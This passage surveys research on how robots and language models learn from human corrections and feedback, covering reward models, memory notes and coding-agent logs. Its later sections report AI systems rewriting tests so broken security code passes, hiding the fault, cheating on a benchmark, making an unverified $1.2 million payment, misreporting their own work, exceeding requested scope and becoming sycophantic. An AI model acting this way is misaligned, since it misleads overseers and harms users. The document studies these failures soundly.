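All the participants had the same goal, to explore as much of the tunnel as possible, and they all saw the same robot do the same things, so differences in what they wanted are unlikely to explain the differences in timing. Comments from the experienced group fit better with an explanation based on what people expected the robot to do. One explained that they had given the robot time to sort itself out, and another comment acknowledged that, with more patience, the robot might have recovered without help. A novice who hasn't seen the robot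 free itself has less reason to wait.

The evidence is limited because only five participants were experienced and the researchers grouped participants by self-reported background. Participants could also intervene only once, which may have encouraged those who expected worse trouble to save their intervention. But the study shows why a robot shouldn't treat an early correction as a sign of high standards. With Wang and colleagues' arm, early corrections were associated with a robot that usually succeeded, and in the tunnels they came from people who didn't know the robot well.

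### Praise that depends on earlier behaviour

Praise and blame don't show the learner what to do instead, but they make it easier to see how the same action can earn opposite responses. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. The shortest safe route was best, a longer safe route was acceptable, and walking straight across the green squares was bad.

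The researchers told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. After each step, people moved a slider between punishment at −50 and reward at +50. In the third round, every dog took the longer safe route. The researchers compared people's scores for the first step of that round, which was the same for every dog.

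The researchers propose that people score an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As before, Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. V(s) is the value of the learner's usual behaviour from that state. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10 points, the longer one 7 and the route across the green 2. The table compares the longer route's advantage under these invented values with the scores people gave.

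| Dog's earlier route | Advantage of the longer route | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Across the green | +5 | +9.8 |
| Longer safe route | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe route | −3 | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it when it didn't. Everyone was teaching the same route, but a system that judged the step by this feedback alone would learn from the first group that it was good and from the second and third that it was bad.

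The advantage formula doesn't fit the middle row. It predicts a neutral response to a dog that does what it always does, but people punished that dog too. They gave it the lowest average score, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. They may have been annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of feedback. If so, they were comparing its behavior with what they expected after training rather than with its past behavior. This resembles Jeon and colleagues' model, in which people punish a robot for falling short of the path they expected.

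Because people's feedback depends on earlier behaviour, it can mislead a robot that stores each piece of feedback as a score for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot and an older method called TAMER, which learns in roughly that way. They trained the robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward because TAMER had treated one reward, after so many, as a lower score for staying still.

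Their own method, COACH, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly:

change in policy settings = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, α is the size of the step, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The last part of the formula points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Even faint praise therefore makes the action more likely, and no feedback means no change. This suits trainers who praise less as the learner improves, because their silence doesn't undo earlier lessons.

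With COACH, the wheeled robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. One of the researchers did the training, using techniques that suited the method, so ordinary users might get worse results. Despite COACH's mathematical guarantee, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the method can behave sub-optimally even when people score actions by their advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

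### Praise as a message

If a dog owner gives a biscuit for every step towards the house, a dog that only wants biscuits can keep walking back and forth to collect more. But the biscuits make sense as a message that the dog is going the right way.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used loops like this to find out how people intend their rewards. In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The possible responses ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The researchers also asked which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing.

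According to their own answers, 36 of the 39 people gave rewards that a treat-seeking dog could exploit by going round in circles. One six-step loop went up the path and back through the garden. It earned the dog a total of 1.20, even after the punishments for walking in the garden, on a scale where the highest reward for a single step is 1. The result was much the same when another 80 people used either purely physical or purely verbal rewards and punishments.

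People used rewards and punishments differently, though. Fifteen of the 39 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. For the second group, a reward meant something like "you're allowed to be there", so a learner would be wrong to take it as "that was the right move".

People might remove the loops once they saw how a learner behaved over time, so in the next experiments each person trained one dog that improved according to a fixed script. People judged the dog's ability very accurately, with an average correlation of 0.95 between their ratings and its true ability in the first version. They judged its improvement since the previous day less accurately, with a correlation of 0.44.

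People's rewards shrank as the dog got better but didn't disappear. After two perfect days, the six-step loop still yielded a reward of 0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it yielded 0.19, which was too small to distinguish from zero, though people still clearly rewarded the correct steps along the path. In a third set of experiments, people trained learning programs that treated feedback either as a reward to maximise or as a message. Ho and colleagues again found that people had a strong tendency to use feedback as a message.

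These results fall between the predictions of two simple models. If praise only labelled an action as correct, it should have stayed constant as the dog improved, whereas praise that measured the action's advantage should have dropped to almost nothing once the dog got everything right. People may have wanted to reassure the dog that it was still on the right track, or they may have been getting bored.

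People who are punished also look for a message in the punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates clearly. A learner that considers only how much a punishment harms it would hardly respond to a harmless one, even when its meaning was obvious.

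## Experiments on how far language models carry a correction

A correction in words is usually clearer than a push or a treat, but the person giving it seldom says how widely it applies. Researchers can measure how far a language model carries a correction by giving it one, asking it many different questions and checking which answers change.

### Feedback meant for some prompts only

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, did this with feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". An assistant that applies it properly drops the emojis from those emails and keeps them in birthday messages. The researchers wrote 50 pieces of feedback and had GPT-4 write another 50, all meant for some contexts only. They tested each piece on three kinds of prompt. One piece asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone:

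| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic queue in Python | Code, no explanation |
| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for language processing? | The usual answer |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | The usual answer |

Near-scope prompts are the hard ones, because they share words or a topic with the feedback.

The researchers' training method, C3PO, builds practice data from a single sentence of feedback. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope ones come from an existing dataset. The model answers them all, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

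L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near scope)

The first penalty is small when the model favours its revised answers over its original ones. The other two are small when it still gives its original answers a high probability, so they keep its behaviour the same where the feedback doesn't apply. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these two penalties.

The table gives results for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The first score, from −1 to 1, measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed elsewhere, so lower is better.

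| Method | Where the feedback applied | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best in cases where the feedback applied, but it also changed many other answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant. Having the model reason first halved this spillover, but the model then ignored the feedback more often when it did apply.

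Stephan and colleagues gave the model feedback that included when it applied, and GPT-4 set the exact boundary and scored most of the answers. Their experiment shows that training can teach a model to apply feedback only within a set boundary. If the feedback had been just "no, shorter", GPT-4 would first have had to guess where the boundary was.

Many newer systems learn from what users say in passing, but they differ in how long they keep it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same feedback can guide a single attempt at a task, persist in a memory file, or permanently change the model's weights. An engineer who chooses where to store a correction such as "no, shorter" therefore partly decides how far it applies, whatever the user meant.

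### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, put corrections into the weights. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The assistant says yes, water is wet, and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." The method then takes four steps:

1. The software adds the complaint to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
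2. The same model reads this longer prompt and calculates how probable each token of its original answer would now be. A token is a word or part of a word. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. The software compares each token's new probability with its old one.
4. Training makes a token more likely if its probability went up, and less likely if it went down.

The comparison in step 3 is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, e) − log π(yᵢ | x, e)

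where yᵢ is the token, x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply, and e is the part of the answer that comes before the token. These invented probabilities show how it works:

| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| the comma | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

The comma gets most of the blame because the answer should have stopped there. After the comma, "water" is a fairly natural next word, with or without the complaint. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have counted against "YES" as well.

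On average, these updates train the model that hasn't seen the complaint to imitate the same model after seeing it, hence the name self-distillation. Nobody has to label the reply as a complaint. When the next message was unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the differences between the two were close to zero and the model learned almost nothing from it.

The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations, which other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. As a check, they trained one model on a random sample of the same size. The table shows that model's scores.

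| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data were awkward because the model was rescoring answers it hadn't written. The users had been replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general quality and lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. When the researchers trained it only to copy the assistants' answers, its general quality score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' replies.

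The method also adapted quickly to one user at a time. Another model simulated a user who liked brief, casual, beginner-friendly answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge model preferred the trained version to the original more than 85 per cent of the time. When the simulated user's tastes flipped after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon reversed what it had learned.

### Which reading self-distillation assumes

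Kleine Buening and colleagues justify the method with the reward reading. They assume the user picks a reply o with probability

P(o | x, y) ∝ P(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

which is the Boltzmann model again, with replies in place of pushes. They also assume that a model reading the reply updates its answer as Bayes' rule would:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · P(o | x, y)

Under these assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the replies the user might give, equals r(x, y) minus a normalising term. Training would then raise the reward the user has in mind. The researchers call both assumptions idealised and offer the derivation as intuition.

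The procedure doesn't need the theory, because it uses the reply however the model interprets it. This works well in the YES or NO case, where the user had already given the instruction and almost everyone would agree that the model should learn to follow such instructions. "No, shorter" is different, because the original request didn't call for a short summary. Training on that correction makes long summaries less likely for later users, including those who want the detail. If the user had written "no, I meant the other contract", a third-position repair, the training could penalize a sensible answer to an ambiguous request.

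In one of the researchers' own examples, a request about one email can affect later ones. A user asks the model to rewrite its draft email in a formal, professional tone. The method penalises "Hey", "Quick" and "Just", and the researchers expect the model to write more formally when it helps the user with future work emails. The user may want that, but Tan and colleagues' filter would probably have discarded the same request as temporary.

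C3PO trains on near-scope prompts to keep other answers from changing, a step that self-distillation lacks. The benchmarks show that training did little damage to the models' general abilities, which is a much weaker test than checking whether a correction to one email changed the next. The simulated users in the personalisation experiments had fixed tastes that applied to every prompt, so the reward reading was correct from the start, as it was in the robot studies with assigned objectives.

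### What users know that models don't

If a model can find its own mistakes, it may have little to learn from a user who points them out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by taking a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts and having another model insert small errors. Some errors removed a crucial detail, so that, for instance, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. The others swapped cause and effect, replaced one name with another, or reversed a logical condition.

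A model then tried to improve each damaged answer, either alone or with simulated feedback at one of three levels. The table shows how often it fixed the inserted error.

| Feedback | Large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

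Elsewhere in the paper, the small model's rates are 42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with full feedback, but the gain is more than 30 points in both sets of figures. Unsurprisingly, models do better when someone gives them the answer. The second row is more interesting, because a bare "that's wrong" helped even though every model had already been asked to improve the answer.

On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the large model addressed the user's point 70 per cent of the time without seeing the feedback and 89 per cent with it. The small model's rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent. These figures are less reliable than those for the inserted errors, because an automated judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect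 and 0 is chance.

The researchers also found that models are poor judges of what feedback adds. They selected cases in which a revision made with feedback fixed the problem and one made without it did not, then asked a stronger model to judge which was better. When the large model had written the revisions, the judge chose the successful one in 55 per cent of cases with inserted errors and 34 per cent of cases with real feedback. It often favoured improvements in style. A company that used such a judge to decide which corrections were worth learning from could discard exactly those that gave the model new information.

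Some real feedback is useful only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a mistake in the recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify the feedback, and it labelled 47.9 per cent as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86 per cent of the labels in a sample. If that share is typical, about half the corrections used to train a model on everyone's replies, as in self-distillation, would suit only some users.

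Feedback can improve later work even when it fails to fix the mistake it addresses. In *Verb-ICL* (2026), a model wrote comments on errors in extracting structured information from text, and a model doing the same task then received the comments as guidance. Only a small fraction of the comments had corrected the original error when tested, yet using all of them beat using only the successful ones in 10 out of 12 settings. The later items belonged to the same task as the errors, so the model had good reason to apply the comments to them.

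A single score would hide much of this content. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two comments, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8. The researchers instead trained a model to produce the kind of answer that would draw a given comment:

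π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(c | x, y)

Here π_ref is the original model and c is the comment. To get a good answer, the user specifies the comment they would like to make, such as "correct, efficient and compact". In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat strong methods that train on scores. It also avoids guessing a lasting preference, since the user states what they want each time. However, many people hope a learning assistant will make that repetition unnecessary.

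### Practice at using corrections

Training can also make a model better at using corrections within a conversation, with no further change to its weights. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), Cook, Antognini and colleagues trained for this at Google DeepMind by turning maths problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model that could see the answer. The student had up to four turns to reach a correct solution, and its reward for doing so shrank with each extra turn.

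The student learned to keep using feedback for up to ten turns, although it had trained on only four. Training on maths also helped it use feedback on code, and training on code helped it use feedback on maths. Using a stronger teacher during training made little difference, so the student seems to have learned a general skill and not just the teacher's maths.

The researchers then tested a different kind of conversation, in which the user reveals a problem one piece at a time. A model trained in the ordinary way, with one attempt per problem, solved 63.7 per cent of these maths problems, hardly more than the 62.7 per cent before training. The model trained in conversations solved 69.9 per cent. Both models scored about 94 per cent when they saw the whole problem at once.

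A large gap remains, and the student may be able to narrow it by asking questions. In another version, the researchers first trained the student on conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with useful questions. On problems revealed piece by piece, the student became more than five times as likely to ask for clarification and made far fewer premature attempts.

Every correction in this training came from a teacher that had the solution or the test results, so the student could only gain by trusting it. Users have neither, and the training gave the student no practice in spotting wrong corrections.

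### When the correction is wrong

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, treat a correction as a hypothesis until the system has checked it. Their software agent moves through simulated households described in text, and a simulated person tells it where to find something. The agent can accept the correction, reject it, look for itself, or ask the person. Their method, GAVA, estimates the probability p that the correction is true and picks the response with the lowest expected cost:

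| Response | Expected cost | With p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − p) × cost of believing a false correction | 0.50 |
| Reject | p × cost of refusing a true one | 0.50 |
| Ask a speaker who always answers correctly | Cost of asking | 0.25 |
| Look, if looking always settles it | Cost of looking | 0.10 |

The last column uses the researchers' default penalties, which are 1 for either mistake. In one run, the person says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent goes there, finds the cabinet closed, opens it and sees a glass bottle and a plate. The agent can reject the correction only after opening the cabinet, because the simulation then lists everything inside.

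Each true correction was paired with a false one that named another place the agent could reach, so always accepting or always rejecting corrections was right half the time. GAVA and an agent that always looked both got every case right, but this was guaranteed because the lists were complete.

Looking every time is slow, so the researchers also gave GAVA a rough idea of where household objects usually are. It could then accept plausible corrections without going to look. In 308 test cases, it made 4 mistakes, compared with 32 for an agent that relied on this knowledge alone. But it wasn't clearly better than an agent that had the same knowledge and could ask the person but couldn't look.

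No people took part, and every method eventually finished every task, so a false correction only delayed the agent. The approach also works only when a correction is about a fact the agent can check. The agent can open a cabinet to see whether the saltshaker is there, but only the user can say whether a summary is too long.

Users can also influence how readily a model agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing it risked making models stubbornly reject valid corrections. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) produced both faults in the same models, using notes the models had written to themselves. In one version, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness instead of advice. In the other, a user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. The model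 then read its note in a new session and assessed some of the user's work.

After the request for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29 per cent of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22 per cent without a note. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem in 84 per cent of pairs, up from 53 per cent. After the complaint about uncritical feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. Both requests were reasonable when the user made them, but neither was relevant to whether the later work was correct.

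### Corrections stored as rules

Many assistants now keep notes on what users have asked them to change. An assistant can err by ignoring a note when it applies or by following it when it doesn't.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the first failure in *TellOnce*, using two months of one person's work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with one of the user's corrections, and turned some of the recurring ones into 19 new tasks. Six models attempted the tasks with different forms of access to the user's earlier corrections.

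| What the model had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and a check on the result | 70.1% |

Even when they had the right rule, the models broke it nearly half the time. Some repeated the rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Finding the relevant rules made no difference on average, but checking the work against them helped considerably.

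After a correction, the TellOnce system decides whether the user wants a lasting change and whether that change applies to everything or just one project. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the scope is unclear. Later feedback can revise or replace a rule. Where possible, the system also writes a check for the rule and tests it on examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope.

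With simulated users, TellOnce led to fewer broken preferences than any rival in all six comparisons. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 39 per cent of its responses with TellOnce, compared with 82 per cent with the best rival and 100 per cent without memory. On another set, the figures were 13, 16 and 56 per cent. Task performance stayed about the same. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a similar system that shows the agent each rule when it has to make the decision. The system reached 95 per cent compliance on a benchmark called DC-Bench, compared with 34 to 49 per cent for systems that store procedures and 12 to 15 per cent for those that store facts.

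These scores mostly reward a system for following rules that apply. A system that also followed rules where they didn't apply would lose few points, unless doing so spoiled the task or broke another preference.

Liang and colleagues measured that second failure. They gave models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user objected with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note. In a new session, the same model was given a high-stakes task that required asking the user or running a check first. In one of these tasks, the model sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

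Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1 per cent of runs. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. All the notes came from coding chores, but they had much the same effect on tasks from everyday life.

A model judge rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than the user's correction. In a related test, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" clearly limits the preference to the current task, but only 32 of 575 notes included that limit. Dabas and colleagues had already seen memory software drop context in the same way.

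Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the same two models the original conversation instead of a note, unsafe actions still rose to between 10 and 60 per cent. The transcript contained the user's exact words and showed that they were about a minor chore, but the models still applied them to the payment. Liang and colleagues therefore separate errors in writing a memory, where the note covers more than the user meant, from errors in reading it, where the model goes beyond what the note covers. A note's text alone is also a poor guide to its danger, since the broadest notes didn't consistently cause the most unsafe actions.

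Procedures spread in the same way as preferences. Models that had correctly updated out-of-date software tests later rewrote correct tests so that broken security code would pass. With its own notes, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent without memory and 1 per cent with transcripts. On a separate benchmark that can be passed only by cheating, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent but barely changed Claude Fable 5's, which rose from 18 to 19 per cent.

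Stored lessons can be too narrow as well as too broad. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) lists both kinds of error among lessons that models wrote for themselves in a simulated science laboratory. One overly broad lesson was that finding an animal at the turtle stage might require observing all its life stages in order.

*The Memory Trap* used tasks designed to expose harm, so its rates are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use. It also loaded each memory automatically, whether or not it was relevant. A system like TellOnce might have classed "you don't need to keep asking me" as an instruction for one chore and stored nothing. Or it might have stored a rule against asking, along with a check that the agent obeyed it.

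## Corrections people give to assistants in everyday use

In everyday use, people decide for themselves whether an answer is worth objecting to, whereas in the experiments on stored rules, researchers supplied both the correction and the later task. Several teams have counted objections using logs, which record what people typed and when they stopped the system. The counts differ greatly, partly because the teams define corrections differently.

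### Counting complaints in chats

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They removed the offensive and non-English conversations, and one of the researchers read the remaining 223, finding 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them.

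| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer left out | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Says what is wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Says only that something is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the assistant | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Praise is rare, perhaps because it can't improve the next answer the way a complaint can. A second person recoded 68 of the conversations and agreed fairly well with the first coder on what counted as feedback. Their agreement score was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

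People may object more than they used to. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 objections. The newer sample had about 41 objections per 100 conversations, and the researchers suggest that people expect more from better models. But the two groups used different systems for different reasons, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations. Of these conversations, 34 came from WildChat, a collection of chats that people let researchers publish in return for free access to ChatGPT. In those 34, feedback appeared in 30 of the first follow-ups and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. *WildReward* (2026) also used WildChat but found negative feedback in only about 17 per cent of 10,000 follow-up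 messages and classed 82 per cent as neutral.

The definitions explain part of this gap. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. In *WildReward*, a message is neutral unless it expresses feedback explicitly. The 34 conversations were also long, with about six labelled messages each, and some conversations may be long because the assistant keeps getting things wrong. Liu and colleagues took the other 75 conversations they labelled from a set that Don-Yehiya and her co-authors had selected for containing feedback, so those conversations can't show how common feedback is.

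Liu and colleagues also looked for what predicts feedback by comparing about 1,000 user prompts that drew complaints, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 random ones from each collection. Refusals didn't explain the complaints, since they made up less than 3 per cent of answers in every group and were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere. Prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers read some of them and found users thanking the assistant for going along with requests it should have turned down. *WildReward* describes the reverse case, where an assistant correctly refuses a sensitive request and the user complains. In both cases, a system that learned only from approval would learn to comply with requests it should refuse.

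These differences are small, and the software that picked out the feedback was poor. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of what it flagged was right.

### Rewording a request

Rewording was the most common kind of feedback in the 2024 count. Many of the users who reworded a request ignored the assistant's answer and asked again as if the conversation had just begun. They may have doubted that the assistant could use an explanation of its mistake, or they may have been in the habit of retyping searches, but we can't tell which from the wording of their messages.

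Other users do explain the misunderstanding. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) has a category for messages in which a student rewords, corrects or narrows a request that ChatGPT misread. One student writes "no i mean without using boolean". Another explains that they wanted to keep the whole essay and only cut about 300 words. These are the third-position repairs that Schegloff found in telephone calls, including the opening "no". The second student was clarifying one request and said nothing about how long essays should be in general.

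People sometimes reword a request when nothing has gone wrong. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports on a commercial design assistant that can search for existing material or generate new material. People reworded their requests more often in the chat than in an ordinary gallery search (44.4 against 33.1 per cent). A new query in the gallery usually means that the results were irrelevant, whereas in the chat it mostly means that the person has seen a design and wants to change it, as in "make it bluer". They may have had no view about the colour until they saw the design. Counting every reworded request as a failure would make the chat seem worse at finding things, although most chat requests never triggered a search.

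### Pushback against coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands by themselves, so developers can object either while the agent is working or after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected after it had finished in about 46 per cent.

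The researchers' "correction" label also covers missing context and changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so the second figure doesn't mean the agent was wrong nearly half the time. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, uses different rules to judge the same kind of message.

| What the developer does | *SWE-chat* | *SWE-WhatIf* |
|---|---|---|
| Adds information the agent could not have had | Correction | Not pushback |
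| Changes the plan for reasons unrelated to the agent's work | Correction | Not pushback |
| Asks a question that doubts a choice the agent made | Usually not pushback | Correction |

The choice of rules matters for a system that learns from these messages. If a developer adds a fact that the agent had no way of knowing, the agent should use the fact but has no reason to treat its earlier action as a mistake.

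The labels are also uncertain. Two people agreed on 89 per cent of a sample of 90 messages, but a small language model labelled the full collection. Its labels matched the agreed human labels 67 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent when the only question was whether a message was pushback. If the model missed pushback and wrongly flagged it equally often, the true rate would be about 43 per cent. If it made mostly one kind of error, the measured rate could be much further off.

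Pushback was most common, at 74 per cent, in work on the visible part of a website or app, where a developer can see at a glance that something looks wrong, and in debugging version-control records. However, 61 per cent of the version-control debugging prompts came from a single project.

Developers often interrupt before the agent has done anything. Claude Code can write a plan and then ask to carry it out. This step made up 0.1 per cent of the agent's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7 per cent of interruptions. These developers were objecting to what the agent was about to do, as in the expectation reading. They had a better basis for their forecast than someone watching a robot arm, because the agent had just written down its plan. In another session, a developer asked for a change to a README file, which introduces the project, and the agent started running installation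 commands. The developer still wanted the same change, so they stopped the agent and sent the original request again, word for word.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what developers objected to. They had a language model search 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that a developer had visibly complained about, then check its findings against the conversation. That left 16,118 episodes, and two experts judged 93 per cent of a sample to be genuine. The sessions include 5,785 from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent.

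The last column of the table is an interpretation of what an agent could learn from each kind of complaint. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an episode could have more than one label.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | What the complaint adds |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Little, because the developer had already said it |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | What they meant this time |
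| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | The real state of the work |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | That the code doesn't work |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | A fact about the project |
| Did more than they asked for | 10.2% | A limit on the task |

The most common complaint was that the agent had ignored an instruction the developer had already given, such as not to ask for confirmation. An agent would be wrong to treat this complaint as new evidence about the developer's preferences, since it already knew the preference and failed to act on it. Correcting a misread request is more informative, but the lesson may apply only to that request. In one case, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with links between them, and the agent built a page that kept loading more results as the user scrolled. The correction made clear what the developer meant by "pagination", but it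 isn't evidence that the developer dislikes scrolling.

Tang and colleagues attributed 15 per cent of episodes to an underspecified request and could not identify a cause in 27 per cent. Causes were hard to judge, and two experts agreed on them only 65 per cent of the time.

Corrections don't seem to carry over well from one session to the next. After a session with a breakdown, the next session on the same project had one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after a session without one. This shows that a correction often fails to prevent another breakdown. It doesn't prove that the agents forgot what people told them, because some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more. Over the 15 months to April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent per message, but violated instructions and false progress reports made up a growing share of those that remained.

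### Why experienced users interrupt more

Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

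Anthropic attributes experienced users' more frequent interruptions to a change in how they supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. It is unlikely that the agent is simply making more mistakes, because experienced users also trust it more.

We can check how far this goes with some rough arithmetic. Suppose interruption rates depend only on whether the agent has to ask permission, and that sessions of both kinds have equal numbers of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 per cent as self-approval goes from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, people would have to interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they don't:

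0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A twentyfold difference seems too large to have a single cause. Experienced users may attempt harder work, and Anthropic found that people interrupted more on complex tasks. Experienced users may also be better at spotting trouble early. People who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product when others stopped, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

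The reasons for interrupting also show that an interruption isn't simply a sign of error. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and these were the most common reasons:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
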